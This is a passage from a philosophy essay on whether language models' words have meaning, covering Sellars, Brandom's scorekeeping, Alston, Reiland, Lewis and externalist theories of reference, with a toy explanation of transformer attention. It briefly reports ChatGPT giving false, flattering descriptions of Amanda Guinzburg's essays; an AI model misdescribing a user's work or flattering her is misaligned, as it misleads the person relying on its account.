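Sellars thinks that even adults do not obey the rules directly in the most basic uses of language, which are still governed by ought-to-bes. A person can decide to look into the next room but cannot decide to take there to be a burglar in it, and Sellars thinks inference is like perception in this respect. In his example, Jones says that all men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men. Smith reasons that he is entitled to say that all men are mortal, and that this entitles him to say that no non-mortals are men, and then he says so. Both men say the same sentences in the same order, but only Jones infers one from the other, while Smith applies a rule about what he may say. If Sellars is right, ordinary reasoning cannot get its meaning from consulting the rules, since someone who always did as Smith does would never simply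 infer anything.

The child eventually learns to talk about words as well as things. She can then criticise other people's use of them, and her own, and only at this point does Sellars regard her as a full member of the linguistic community. But her words already had meaning, because he holds that the functioning that gives utterances their meaning can exist "merely at the level of uniformities" in a beginner. Earlier still, when she only makes noises that sound like words, we treat them as words "by courtesy and anticipation". Sellars wrote that a child properly says things once she has got the hang of how her utterances function. This conflicts with any defence of premise (2) that extends the courtesy to the beginner and holds that her words count only because she will one day grasp the rules. On his view, somebody must recognise the rules, but it need not be the speaker, so he would reject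 the premise for beginners.

Sellars's view is less generous to language models than this suggests, because he is strict about how utterances must function. He thinks every language includes three kinds of pattern. Speakers respond to what they perceive, as with "This is red". They move from some sentences to others, and they avoid combinations like "It is raining and it is not raining" (he thinks the avoidance matters far more than the positive patterns). They also act on what they say, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and then raises it. A model that handles only text makes the moves between sentences and at best a poor version of the others. Gauker (2025), in an essay comparing Sellars with Donald Davidson, complains that Sellars never clearly explains what these moves are. Without an explanation, we can't tell whether labelling a photograph or running code would be enough.

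### Brandom's scorekeeping

In Sellars's account, a speaker's trainers hold her to the rules. Robert Brandom gives this role to everyone she talks to. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (2015), he considers a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may respond to red things as reliably as a person does, but it has not taken on a commitment, any more than iron does when it reliably rusts in the damp. A person who says "That's red" is bound to accept that the thing is coloured, and others may ask her how she knows.

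Each speaker, on Brandom's account, keeps a running score of what the others are committed and entitled to. Three relations between claims determine how the score changes:

*Commitment-preserving inference from p to q*: anyone committed to p is thereby committed to q.

*Entitlement-preserving inference from p to q*: anyone entitled to p is thereby entitled to q, unless her other commitments rule q out.

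*Incompatibility of p and q*: anyone committed to one of them cannot be entitled to the other.

The content of a sentence is then, roughly, the difference that asserting it would make to any given score. The inferences need not be valid in formal logic, and they can depend on matters of fact. If a visitor says that the yacht *John B.* is in a harbour, anyone who knows that all the yachts there are sloops will treat the visitor as committed to its being a sloop, whether or not the visitor realises it. People can also take on incompatible commitments. A man who promises to spend all day in his office and also promises to drive a friend to the airport that afternoon is bound by both promises, though he is entitled to neither.

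Brandom also argues that commitments follow from incompatibilities between claims. Any claim incompatible with "Spain has a capital" is also incompatible with "Madrid is the capital of Spain". So a speaker who says that Madrid is the capital must be able to answer any challenge to the claim that Spain has one. Since being committed to a claim is largely a matter of having to answer for it, she is also committed to the claim that Spain has a capital.

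Suppose Marta and Tom are talking about Spain while a friend, Ines, keeps score. Ines knows that Madrid is inland and Barcelona is on the coast, but she doesn't know which city is the capital.

Marta claims that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Ines records that Marta is committed to this claim and also to the claim that Spain's capital is inland, which follows from it given what Ines knows. Marta has this second commitment even if she has never seen a map. By default, Ines also treats Marta as entitled to her original claim, and this licenses Tom to repeat it. If anyone questioned him, he could refer them to Marta instead of giving his own reasons.

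Tom objects that the capital is Barcelona. In a typical challenge like this one, someone with an equally good default entitlement asserts something incompatible. Marta keeps all her commitments, but she loses her entitlement until she defends it. Tom has taken on commitments too, and his claim also needs a defence because it clashes with hers.

Marta replies that Spain's parliament and ministries are in Madrid. Tom doesn't dispute this, so she is entitled to it, and it entitles her to her original claim. It doesn't strictly imply that claim, since a parliament can sit outside the capital, as the Dutch parliament does in The Hague. But entitlement requires only a good reason that nothing else on her score defeats. Tom has offered no reason and can no longer license others to repeat what he said. He can't adopt Marta's claim on her authority either, because his commitment to Barcelona being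 the capital prevents him from being entitled to the claim that Madrid is.

When Tom takes it back, Ines deletes his commitment to Barcelona and, with it, his commitment to a capital on the coast. He also regains the licence he had at the start to repeat that Madrid is the capital, though he is not committed to it until he does. Ball points out in *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* that a retraction does not undo the assertion. It ends a commitment from that moment on, so Marta can still truthfully say that Tom was committed to Barcelona a minute ago.

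| Ines's score after | Marta | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's claim | Committed to: Madrid is the capital; the capital is inland. Entitled to both by default. | No commitments. May repeat Marta's claim and refer challengers to her. |
| Tom's challenge | Same commitments. Entitlement lapses until she defends it. | Committed to: Barcelona is the capital; the capital is on the coast. Needs a defence too. |
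| Marta's reason | Also committed to: parliament and ministries are in Madrid. Entitled to all three. | Same commitments. Entitled to neither. |
| Tom's retraction | No change. | No commitments. May repeat Marta's claim again. |

Tom keeps his own score, and there is no official one. A listener who thought Madrid was a port would have recorded different commitments for Marta.

To take part, a speaker must keep score on others as well as be scored by them, so she must be able to tell what counts as a reason for what. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, describes this ability as know-how. People without the word "if" could still treat one claim as following from another and would only lack a way to say so. A speaker can also be committed to the consequences of a claim without reciting them. Simonelli (2026), in *An Act-Based Approach to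 Assertibles and Instantiables*, says that she must be prepared to make the further claim, and defend it, if someone appropriately prompts her.

Ball doubts that speakers always need further reasons for what they assert. Someone who says that there is a goldfinch in the yard can add that she sees it. If a friend questions this too, she may have no more reasons to offer, but she need not take anything back. Ball also denies that assertions generally license others to repeat them. A person who believes a lie and passes it on has an excuse, but not the right to say it. An interpreter who translates the same lie needs no excuse, because she has asserted nothing. Ball concedes that Brandom can explain the lie by saying that only speakers who are entitled to a claim can pass entitlement on. The goldfinch case is harder for Brandom to explain, and Ball prefers to say that one is entitled to assert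 whatever one knows.

### MacFarlane's doubt

Brandom is a pragmatist about meaning, in that he wants to explain what sentences mean by what people do with them. MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, distinguishes weak and strong forms of this pragmatism. Weak pragmatists hold that we understand notions like truth and content only through their part in explaining how people use language. Davidson accepted this and still built his theory of meaning on truth, so weak pragmatism gives no reason to prefer Brandom's scorekeeping to a theory based on truth. Strong pragmatists want to define the basic notions of a theory of meaning entirely in terms of what people do, or may or must do. Strong pragmatism would favour Brandom's account if he could give such definitions.

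Brandom's basic notions are commitment and entitlement, so he would have to define what it is to be committed to a claim. An obligation to pay taxes is easy to understand, but MacFarlane has no idea what an obligation to the claim that frogs are amphibians would be. It can't be an obligation to assert everything that follows from the claim, because a claim has infinitely many consequences. Defining it as an obligation to defend the claim against challenges would be circular, because defending the claim means showing that one is entitled to the commitment.

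Perhaps a commitment is more like a strike in baseball. A strike is an item in a score, and we understand it by learning what puts it there and what it leads to. Three strikes oblige a batter to give up his turn, but a strike is not itself an obligation. MacFarlane imagines scorekeepers who follow a rule book to write sentences in the red and yellow columns of a notebook, and who never mention commitments. If a player has a sentence in the red column that is missing from the yellow one, the others may penalise her. These people would be playing Brandom's game under different names, but nobody would be tempted to say that "red" means an obligation. Brandom's notions would then be connected with what people may and must do about as indirectly as Davidson's notion of truth is.

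Brandom might do better to start from the scorekeeper's attitude. Then Ines treats Marta as committed to a claim if Ines takes herself to be entitled to penalise Marta for it unless Marta is entitled to the commitment. MacFarlane replies that this still leaves Marta's entitlement unexplained, and he doesn't settle whether anyone could explain it without presupposing commitment. Simonelli's formulation avoids the problem of endless consequences because nobody has to volunteer them, but the word "defend" makes the account circular again.

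Scorekeeping could describe conversation well even if Brandom cannot complete the definition. But without a definition in terms of what people do and permit, we can't tell just by observing a conversation whether a new kind of speaker has undertaken a commitment. Philosophers who apply Brandom to chatbots disagree about whether chatbots undertake commitments.

MacFarlane also notices that Brandom requires less reasoning from speakers than he appears to. The score does not depend on how a speaker arrived at a claim. If Marta memorised the capital at school and never connected it with the parliament, citing the parliament as her reason still restores her entitlement. This matters for any speaker, human or chatbot, whose stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

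### Answering for what one says

William Alston puts more weight on the speaker's own responsibility. In the early 1960s he proposed that a sentence's meaning is its potential for performing illocutionary acts. To perform an illocutionary act is to say something with a certain content, such as stating that a window is shut or asking somebody to open it. In *Sentence Meaning and Illocutionary Act Potential*, Alston (1977) remarked that hardly anyone had developed the idea since. According to a review of his book *Illocutionary Acts and Sentence Meaning*, he distinguishes these acts from merely uttering a sentence and from affecting the audience, for example by persuading them.

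According to Alston, a speaker says something, and doesn't merely utter a sentence, by taking responsibility for certain conditions. Someone who asks a friend to open the window takes responsibility for its being shut and for her having an interest in its being open. If it is already open, the friend can fairly correct her. The sentence has its meaning because a rule permits people to utter it only when conditions like these hold. Similarly, anyone who states that Madrid is the capital of Spain has to answer for its being so. Alston rejects the suggestion that saying something requires an intention to make the hearer believe something. Counterexamples are easy to think of, such as a witness who testifies knowing that the jury will not believe a word.

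On this view, to recognise a rule is to make oneself open to correction under it. A speaker can do this without being able to state the rule. But she has to accept that the correction is justified, not just change her behaviour afterwards, as a dog might.

Reiland (2022), in *Rules of use*, defends a similar view and spells out a sample rule:

For every speaker s, s may use "Ouch!" if and only if s is in pain.

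The condition after "if and only if" is the meaning of the word. A sentence about permission is a rule only if it is in force. New York City forbids drivers to turn right at a red light and Los Angeles does not, because only New York's authorities have put that rule into force. Nobody enacted the rule for "Ouch!", so it is in force only because speakers of English generally accept it.

To speak a language, Reiland says, is to use its words while their rules are in force for you. You don't have to obey them. Someone who cries "Ouch!" to fake an injury breaks the rule, but the word means what it always does. Nor do you have to decide to come under the rules, as people decide to play chess. When a competent speaker talks in company, others presume that she is speaking the local language unless she opts out, for example by making it clear that she is testing a microphone. (Reiland would therefore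 deny that the sound engineer says anything about Spain, whereas Williams and Bayne would call her words meaningful. They can agree that the sentence has a meaning in English.)

The presumption covers only competent members of the community, so a parrot does not qualify merely because it never opts out. Accepting a rule is also demanding. Reiland borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart the idea that people who accept a rule have beliefs that match it, tend to judge conduct by it, disapprove of breaches and let others judge them by it too. With ambiguous words, Reiland holds that the speaker must also choose which rule to accept, because the presumption that someone is speaking English does not settle whether "Bertrand went to the bank" is about money or a river. Many common words are ambiguous, and anyone who denies that language models have the right intentions, as Hattiangadi and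 Schoubye do, will see the same obstacle in this choice.

Timothy Williamson proposes a weaker condition. According to *Norms of Speech Acts*, he holds that a speaker must be sensitive to some extent to the difference between keeping a constitutive rule and breaking it. He was writing about assertion, but the condition could also apply to words. It would exclude the person reading out Estonian and include a child too young to disapprove of anyone's grammar.

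Reiland's sample rule for an ordinary statement also has an awkward consequence. It permits people to use the sentence only if they believe its content, so a liar who tells a tourist that Barcelona is the capital of Spain breaks a rule of English, although her English is faultless and she seems to have broken only the norm of assertion. Reiland could replace this condition, which he kept from Lewis to make the two theories easy to compare. But it is easy to build a norm of assertion into a theory of meaning by accident. Alston has a similar problem, since someone who is honestly mistaken about Spain's capital would break his rule.

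### Lewis on convention

Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explained meaning by regularities in what people do, together with their beliefs and preferences about them. Driving on the right is a convention because drivers want to keep to the same side and either side would serve. As Reiland sets out the definition, a regularity in a community's behaviour is a convention if its members, with few exceptions:

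1. conform to it;
2. believe that almost everyone conforms to it;
3. expect this to continue, which gives them a reason to go on conforming;
4. prefer general conformity to slightly less than general conformity;
5. could have had a different regularity that met the same conditions;
6. have common knowledge of all this, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

A community speaks English if it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in English. Speakers try to utter only sentences that are true in English, and hearers tend to believe them.

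Conventions give people reasons to conform, and those who depart from them may suffer for it. But these reasons depend on what people want, and other reasons can outweigh them. A driver who has to swerve round a fallen tree on an empty road has no reason left to keep to the right. A rule, as Reiland understands it, stays in force even when someone has excellent reason to break it. Lewis's account of convention doesn't need obligations of that kind, because it relies only on reasons that depend on what people want.

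Lewis's definition does require speakers to have a great many beliefs. A three-year-old probably has no view about what everyone knows everyone prefers. But her words can still have their English meanings, because a convention can hold in a community despite exceptions. "Madrid" would still be the English name of the city even if she met none of the six conditions. Lewis's definition supports premise (2) only if each speaker has to be a party to the convention.

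Those who explain meaning by conventions usually require each speaker to try to conform to them. Reiland's main objection is that liars don't try. Someone who knows that Ludwig Wittgenstein was Austrian might tell a trusting friend that he was German. She uses the sentence with its ordinary meaning, though she is not trying to be truthful. If meaning comes from rules, lying is not a problem for the theory, because people often break rules that are in force.

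A follower of Lewis could reply that the liar exploits the convention without conforming to it. She expects her friend to take her for a truthful speaker, and the lie works only if he does. This seems right for ordinary lies, but it does not cover a lie that the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe. The two theories may also be compatible. Reiland allows that rules might explain what it is for a word to have meaning, while conventions explain what puts those rules in force.

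### What the theories ask of a speaker

The argument needs a requirement that small children meet and language models don't, but few of these qualify. Training by people who know the rules doesn't separate the two, because fine-tuning is partly training of that kind. Requiring mutual belief might exclude models, but it would probably exclude the children too. Requiring speakers to accept responsibility is more promising, though a two-year-old can hardly answer for what she says. Adults treat her as someone who will be able to, and if that is enough to distinguish her from a model, then part of what premise (2) requires lies outside the speaker.

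| Theory | Can state the rule | Responds to correction in practice | Accepts responsibility | Shares mutual beliefs | Treatment by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellars, beginner | No | Yes, during training | No | No | Trainers who know the rules must shape her speech |
| Sellars, full member | Yes, at least for some rules | Yes, and corrects herself | Yes, when she trains and criticises | No | Others can criticise her and she them |
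| Brandom | No, know-how is enough | Yes, when others challenge her | Yes | No | Others must keep score on her |
| Alston | No | Yes | Yes | No | Others may correct her |
| Reiland | No, but needs some idea of the meaning | Yes | Yes, by letting others judge her | No | Others presume that she is speaking their language |
| Lewis, for a party to the convention | No | No | No | Yes | Almost everyone else must conform |

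## Whether a model's words inherit meaning from the people who wrote its training text

On Sellars's account, a beginner's words can have meaning because her parents recognise the rules, even though she does not. A critic of premise (2) can argue similarly that even if somebody has to recognise the rules for "Madrid", it need not be the speaker. A language model got the word from the people who wrote its training text, and they recognised the rules.

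The most developed versions of this reply are about names and other words that refer to things. They rely on externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

### Luke and Peano

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might come about. In the first, ants at a picnic happen to trace it in the sand as they walk. In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

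Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made the same mistake, so his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If a name referred to whoever best fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen follow Kripke in thinking that the name's history connects it to Peano. People used the name for him and passed it on until it reached Luke through the article.

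Common nouns can work the same way. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong. According to Hilary Putnam, this is because the speaker defers to experts, so her word refers to whatever they call beeches.

A model that trained on Luke's article might produce the same sentence. Sceptics object that the model has only processed strings of symbols, and the form of a string does not determine what it refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the histories of the strings in the training text can settle what they refer to, even if the model has no access to those histories. Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either. Whether the model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs, as Luke does, to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

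They leave this open, but they think that models' fairly ordinary use of language counts in favour of membership. They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, with a screen that shows him text and sends his replies. If Izzy learned to use the screen competently, most people would say that he had joined our linguistic community and could refer to Peano. The example makes it hard to insist that a speaker needs more than text. But Izzy has a human mind, and one of his messages is "Get me out of here!", so the example doesn't answer someone whose objection is that models lack intentions, rather than that they lack contact with the world.

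Luke's case has a similar limit. He is badly wrong about Peano, but he takes "Peano" to be somebody's name and uses it to refer to whoever the article was about. So the case refutes premise (2) only if recognising the rule for a name includes being able to identify its bearer.

### Borrowing a name

Kripke required that people who pick up a name intend to use it with the same reference as those they heard it from. Suppose someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to her pet aardvark. She got the name from a chain of speakers that leads back to the emperor, but when she calls the aardvark she is not talking about him. Anything without intentions would fail Kripke's requirement.

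Mandelkern and Linzen think that any such intention must be very modest, because children use names successfully without clear ideas about reference or linguistic communities. They don't settle whether a model could have it. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model doesn't need it. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and he distinguishes between first picking up a name and using it later. People mostly use familiar names automatically, so he thinks that not intending to change the reference is enough for later use. A model with no intentions meets that condition trivially. When a speaker first picks up a name, something has to connect her future use with other people's past use. An intention usually makes this connection in people, but Koch says that a model's design makes it, because pre-training makes a network apply words as its training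 text applies them.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from. Some of those texts record people apologising, or describing a beach ball in front of them, and a model that cannot see does nothing like describing a ball in front of it. Green seems to demand more similarity than Koch needs. A blind person can refer to the beach ball, and a name can keep its reference while much else about its use changes.

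A bigger problem for Koch is his claim that models are built so that cases like the aardvark cannot occur. A user can tell a chatbot that she has named her aardvark Napoleon, and it will discuss what Napoleon should eat. Models can also introduce names of their own. Stone and Stojnić discuss an experiment in which Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure and describe him. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Starlight is presumably Robespierre, but no chain of earlier speakers connects him with that name.

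Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the name "Marion Starlight" could refer to Robespierre only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić disagree. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and means to describe the politician Paul Barras, but misremembers the history and writes much the same text as GPT-4. They hold that this text is about Robespierre, whatever the friend intended. The friend's case differs from Luke's false claim about Peano, because Luke used a name that already had a bearer. "Marion Starlight" is new, and Kripke allowed that a description can give a new name its reference, so the friend may not be making false claims about Barras. The example at least shows that inheritance cannot fully explain what a model's names refer to.

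In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) prefers Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans thought that Kripke had chosen the wrong intention. In his account, a community associates a body of information with the bearer of a name. Producers in this naming practice can recognise the bearer and add new information. Consumers only receive the information that producers supply, but they still use the name in the fullest sense. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use, so they depend on people for these names, while people as a whole do not depend on models.

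This is an attractive compromise, but Evans also required speakers to show that they intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops that requirement. He acknowledges that its main purpose was to settle which practice a speaker is taking part in when several people share a name, so he needs another way to settle it.

### Uttering words as words

Green has a more direct argument, which covers words like "all" and "might" as well as names. It starts from J. L. Austin's distinction between three things a speaker can do:

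- A *phatic act* is uttering words as words of a language, with some sensitivity to its grammar.
- A *locutionary act* is uttering them with an understanding of what they mean.
- An *illocutionary act* is the kind that Alston's theory starts from, such as asserting, warning or promising.

Someone who doesn't know what "Mbwa anabweka" means might still know that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun followed by a verb. If she utters it, she performs a phatic act, and her words mean that the dog barks. If dust happened to settle in the same shape, there would be no words, because grammar played no part in forming the shape. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings.

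Green and Reiland can both accept that the Swahili sentence is true if the dog barks, and that the person who uttered it has not said that it does. Reiland denied that a person reading out Estonian has said anything about snow, and Green also reserves reports like "she said that the dog barks" for speakers who understand the sentence.

A model's sensitivity to grammar cannot by itself give its words meaning. Grindrod imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would probably predict the text very well, and its own sentences would follow the same patterns, but they would not be about anything. A phatic act therefore carries meaning only if the language already has meaning and the output belongs to that language rather than just resembling it.

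Ruth Millikan's theory explains what this belonging consists in. People go on using a word or a type of sentence because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Declarative sentences, for example, give hearers beliefs. A particular utterance has its meaning because it continues this history, and its words are reproduced partly because of what they do for people. The speaker needs no accompanying mental state. The ants' pattern does not continue the history, because its resemblance to English is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks that a language model's output does, because pre-training makes the model sensitive to the factors that led people to choose one word over another.

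He would exclude a much simpler program that always picks the word most likely to follow the previous one, since its statistics are too shallow to reflect what words are for. But it is not obvious that he can. The program puts "of" after "capital" because people have found it useful to talk about capitals of countries, so the function of the phrase partly explains the output. If that is enough to give the output content, then even very simple programs can produce output with content.

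In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner warn that a causal link inherited from human speakers might not be enough to give a model's words meaning unless the model has also acquired functions that concern the world. Grindrod agrees that predicting text does not give a model such functions, and that a model may need them to have thoughts. But he denies that every user of a public language must meet the conditions for having thoughts, because the language is meaningful before any particular user starts using it.

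### What the designers intended

The people who build a system might supply the missing intention. This explanation works well for older programs that generate text. A bank's form letter uses "you" for customers its designers have never heard of, and a sign at a railway station displays delays that nobody foresaw when writing the software. The words still have a clear meaning because the designers decided which words should express which data.

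Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots are different, because no designer decides what a chatbot's sentences should express. When ChatGPT offered to look at "those pieces", nobody at OpenAI had decided that the phrase would refer to Amanda Guinzburg's essays.

They are right about particular sentences, but companies surely intend, in general, that a chatbot's replies should be in the user's language and have their ordinary meanings. Kripke's requirement is also general, since someone who borrows a name can intend to keep its reference without knowing what the name refers to. So the designers' intention might explain why the output is English and not something that just happens to look like English, but it could not explain why an ambiguous word has one of its meanings and not another.

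### Bats and boots

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that ambiguity shows why other people's recognition of the rules can't be enough. In their example, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window. The conventions of English allow two readings, and what she has in mind determines which one applies. They add a variation in which Sita can't tell whether the thing is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. It would then be very odd for her to say this, which suggests that sincere speakers normally have one meaning in mind.

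Sometimes a speaker's intention has to determine which variety of English she is using. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car's trunk in Britain. Yet if Sita says this to Canadians in Toronto, she has no reason to expect them to think of a car, so she can't intend to tell them about one. Conventions limit what she can mean, and her intention determines which of the remaining meanings applies.

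Hattiangadi and Schoubye require such intentions for every word, but only implicit ones. Sita has a system of concepts that correspond to the words she understands, including two concepts for "bat". This correspondence encodes her implicit beliefs about what the words mean. If a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say the sentence, this counts as an implicit intention to talk about the animal. In their version of the Peano example, Lucy acquires a concept of Peano from a webpage, and she borrows the name successfully because this concept explains her later use of it. If she gave the same name to her aardvark, she would need a second concept.

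Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that the intention which selects a word's meaning can sometimes belong to someone other than the speaker. Suppose Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, but doesn't know which kind of bat they meant. If she later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window," the original speaker's intention determines what she has reported. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think such cases are rare among people, but a defender of inheritance could say that they are normal for models.

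Another exception concerns "Malik is quite tall". Malik is 130 centimetres tall, so the sentence is true if it compares him with other five-year-olds and false if it compares him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that if a model produced this sentence, what it said would be indeterminate, unless the output was "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. But nearly everything a chatbot produces is a response to a prompt. If a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old, the question supplies the comparison.

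Some outputs will remain ambiguous even in context. Green accepts that there may then be no fact about which reading is correct, and points out that people are sometimes ambiguous without realising it. This seems reasonable for a stray sentence about a boot, but it gives us no reason to think that an answer to a question about car luggage is equally indeterminate.

### How a model represents "bat"

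If implicit intentions are just connections between inner representations and speech, whether models have them is partly an empirical question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models do not, partly because "bat" always has the same vector. However, this is true only where the word enters the network. They give the example of a user who asks whether any mammals can fly and is told that a bat is a mammal that can fly. In their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in this reply.

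Almost all language models are transformers, and Grindrod describes how this type of network works context into a word's vector. The network first divides the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table. An attention layer then calculates three new vectors from each starting vector. The first, called a query, is used to search for relevant words. The second, a key, determines how well a word matches other words' queries, and the third, a value, is what the word contributes when there is a match. The layer compares the query for "bat" with the keys of the words it can draw on, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The output for "bat" is a weighted sum of the values:

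output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ to vₙ are the values and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. The network uses this output to update the vector for "bat" and passes the result to the next layer, which repeats the process with different calculations.

A toy example with made-up numbers shows the effect. The first number in each vector stands for animals and the second for sport. The values are (1, 1) for "bat", (2, 0) for "vampire" and (0, 2) for "baseball", and "bat" gives equal weight to itself and the word before it. The output for "bat" is then (1.5, 0.5) in "vampire bat" and (0.5, 1.5) in "baseball bat". Real vectors have thousands of numbers, few of which have such a simple interpretation, but context separates the two uses in the same general way.

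When a chatbot's network processes a word, it can usually use only earlier text. The question about flying mammals comes before the reply, so it affects the network's state when the network selects "bat". That state will differ from its state after a question about what baseball players hit the ball with. Context also undermines Hattiangadi and Schoubye's worry about the name "Muhammad". They suggest that a model's only vector for the name might come mainly from text about a famous boxer, so that a chatbot telling some other Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer. But once the network has processed a conversation about credit, it no longer represents the name by that vector alone.

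Stone and Stojnić cite two studies as evidence that networks separate fine-grained word senses. Both examined BERT, an older transformer that researchers used mainly for analysing text. Grindrod cites another study of BERT, in which researchers trained small classifiers to read off parts of speech, and which expressions refer to the same thing, from the network's vectors. (A classifier can find information in a network that the network itself does not use, a difficulty that also affects probes for belief-like states.)

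A model can separate two senses of "bat" without representing animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that any set of vectors, however good, is open to many interpretations. But an externalist doesn't expect the vectors to determine what a word refers to, because the word's history does that. The network's state determines which of two words with different histories the model has produced. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have good arguments that neither the history nor the state is enough alone, but they don't show that the two are insufficient together.

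Their other arguments seem weaker. They note that tokens often don't match meaningful units, and that a transformer could also process proteins or the brain activity of a fish, so nothing in it indicates that its vectors encode language. But human hearers also have to find words in a continuous stream of sound, where "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it" (Stone and Stojnić's example). And nothing in a nerve cell indicates whether the signals it receives came from speech, yet the whole person understands English. The corresponding fact about a transformer's calculations therefore can't settle the matter either.

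A better argument is that chatbots usually choose each token partly by chance, and the options need not express the same thing. Sita may hesitate between several ways to give directions to New York University, but they will all describe the route she has in mind, whereas a chatbot might give inconsistent directions on different occasions. This is a reason to doubt that the chatbot always has a definite message to convey. But someone who rolled a die to choose between "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" would still produce a true or false sentence.

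### Ordinary meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić also defend this combination of history and selection for human speech. Two English words have the form "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for a loud noise began as an imitation of a sound. On their account, the word a speaker produces depends on which entry is selected from her mental lexicon, her store of known words. Two people use the same word if their entries go back, through chains of speakers, to the same coinage. The conventions of the language then give the word its meaning.

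Selection happens automatically and sometimes goes wrong, as in the slip that produced "rats" instead of "cats". Both their account and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's explain why Sita's sentence is about an animal, since she both intended and selected the word for the animal. Only slips of the tongue help to decide between the two accounts, and in a slip the word seems to keep its ordinary meaning.

Stone and Stojnić think models acquire and select words in a similar way. During training, occurrences of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" push its representation in one direction, and occurrences near "din" and "banging" in another. The resulting patterns affect which words the model produces.

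Words like "he" and "that" are harder, because their conventional meanings leave open what they refer to. Many philosophers think that the speaker's intention settles this, but Stone and Stojnić argue that the structure of the conversation does. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if the poking was a result of the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two similar events. They also use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler:

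"Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her."

People tend to hear this as a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". Thatcher is the only woman mentioned and the obvious person to have in mind, so the sentence should sound fine if intentions determine what the pronoun refers to. This is good evidence that linguistic rules restrict what a pronoun can refer to, but it is less clear that they always leave just one possibility. The sentence about Phil has two readings, and on Stone and Stojnić's view the speaker produces one of two sentences with different structures. They would have to show that a model's internal state selects a structure as well as a word. Grindrod suggests the more modest position that communicative intentions are one way, but not the only way, for an utterance to get its meaning.

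Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue against the idea that models are sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Suppose a community spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If its writing had all the same statistics as ours, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. So the model depends on the statistics of the writing, not on its meanings.

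Putnam used a similar thought experiment to support externalism. He imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, a person on Earth and her counterpart on Twin Earth could have had matching beliefs, yet each would have referred to a different liquid when she said "water". An externalist would likewise expect the two models' words to differ in meaning, because one model produces sentences of English and the other sentences of English*, even though their weights are identical. The argument shows that a model's weights do not fix what its words mean, but anyone who thinks the words inherit their meaning already believes that.

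### Content without anyone's claim

The case for inherited content is fairly strong where convention and the conversation leave only one reasonable reading, as when a chatbot is asked for the capital of Spain. The answer "Madrid" is then true, and "Barcelona" would have been false. Guinzburg can say that ChatGPT's descriptions of her essays were false without pretending that a person wrote them. Premise (2) would have to be weakened, for example to the claim that somebody must recognise the rules and that the utterance must be connected in the right way with the language those rules govern.

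A model's answer would not be an assertion just because its words inherited meaning. Stone and Stojnić imagine a program that finds relevant passages in a collection of texts and stitches them together with simple paraphrases. By their standard its output is meaningful, although everyone would agree that the process is mindless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* has the same meaning as the book, but nobody thinks the photocopier has made claims about pesticides. A model could also perform the phatic acts Green describes without asserting anything, and he takes no position on whether models do anything more.

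The photocopy reproduces claims that Carson made and could defend, but a chatbot often produces a sentence that nobody has written before. ChatGPT's output to Guinzburg described her essay as "stunning". That word got its meaning from generations of English speakers, but none of them had claimed that her essay was stunning.

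## Whether a chatbot can be bound by the norms of assertion

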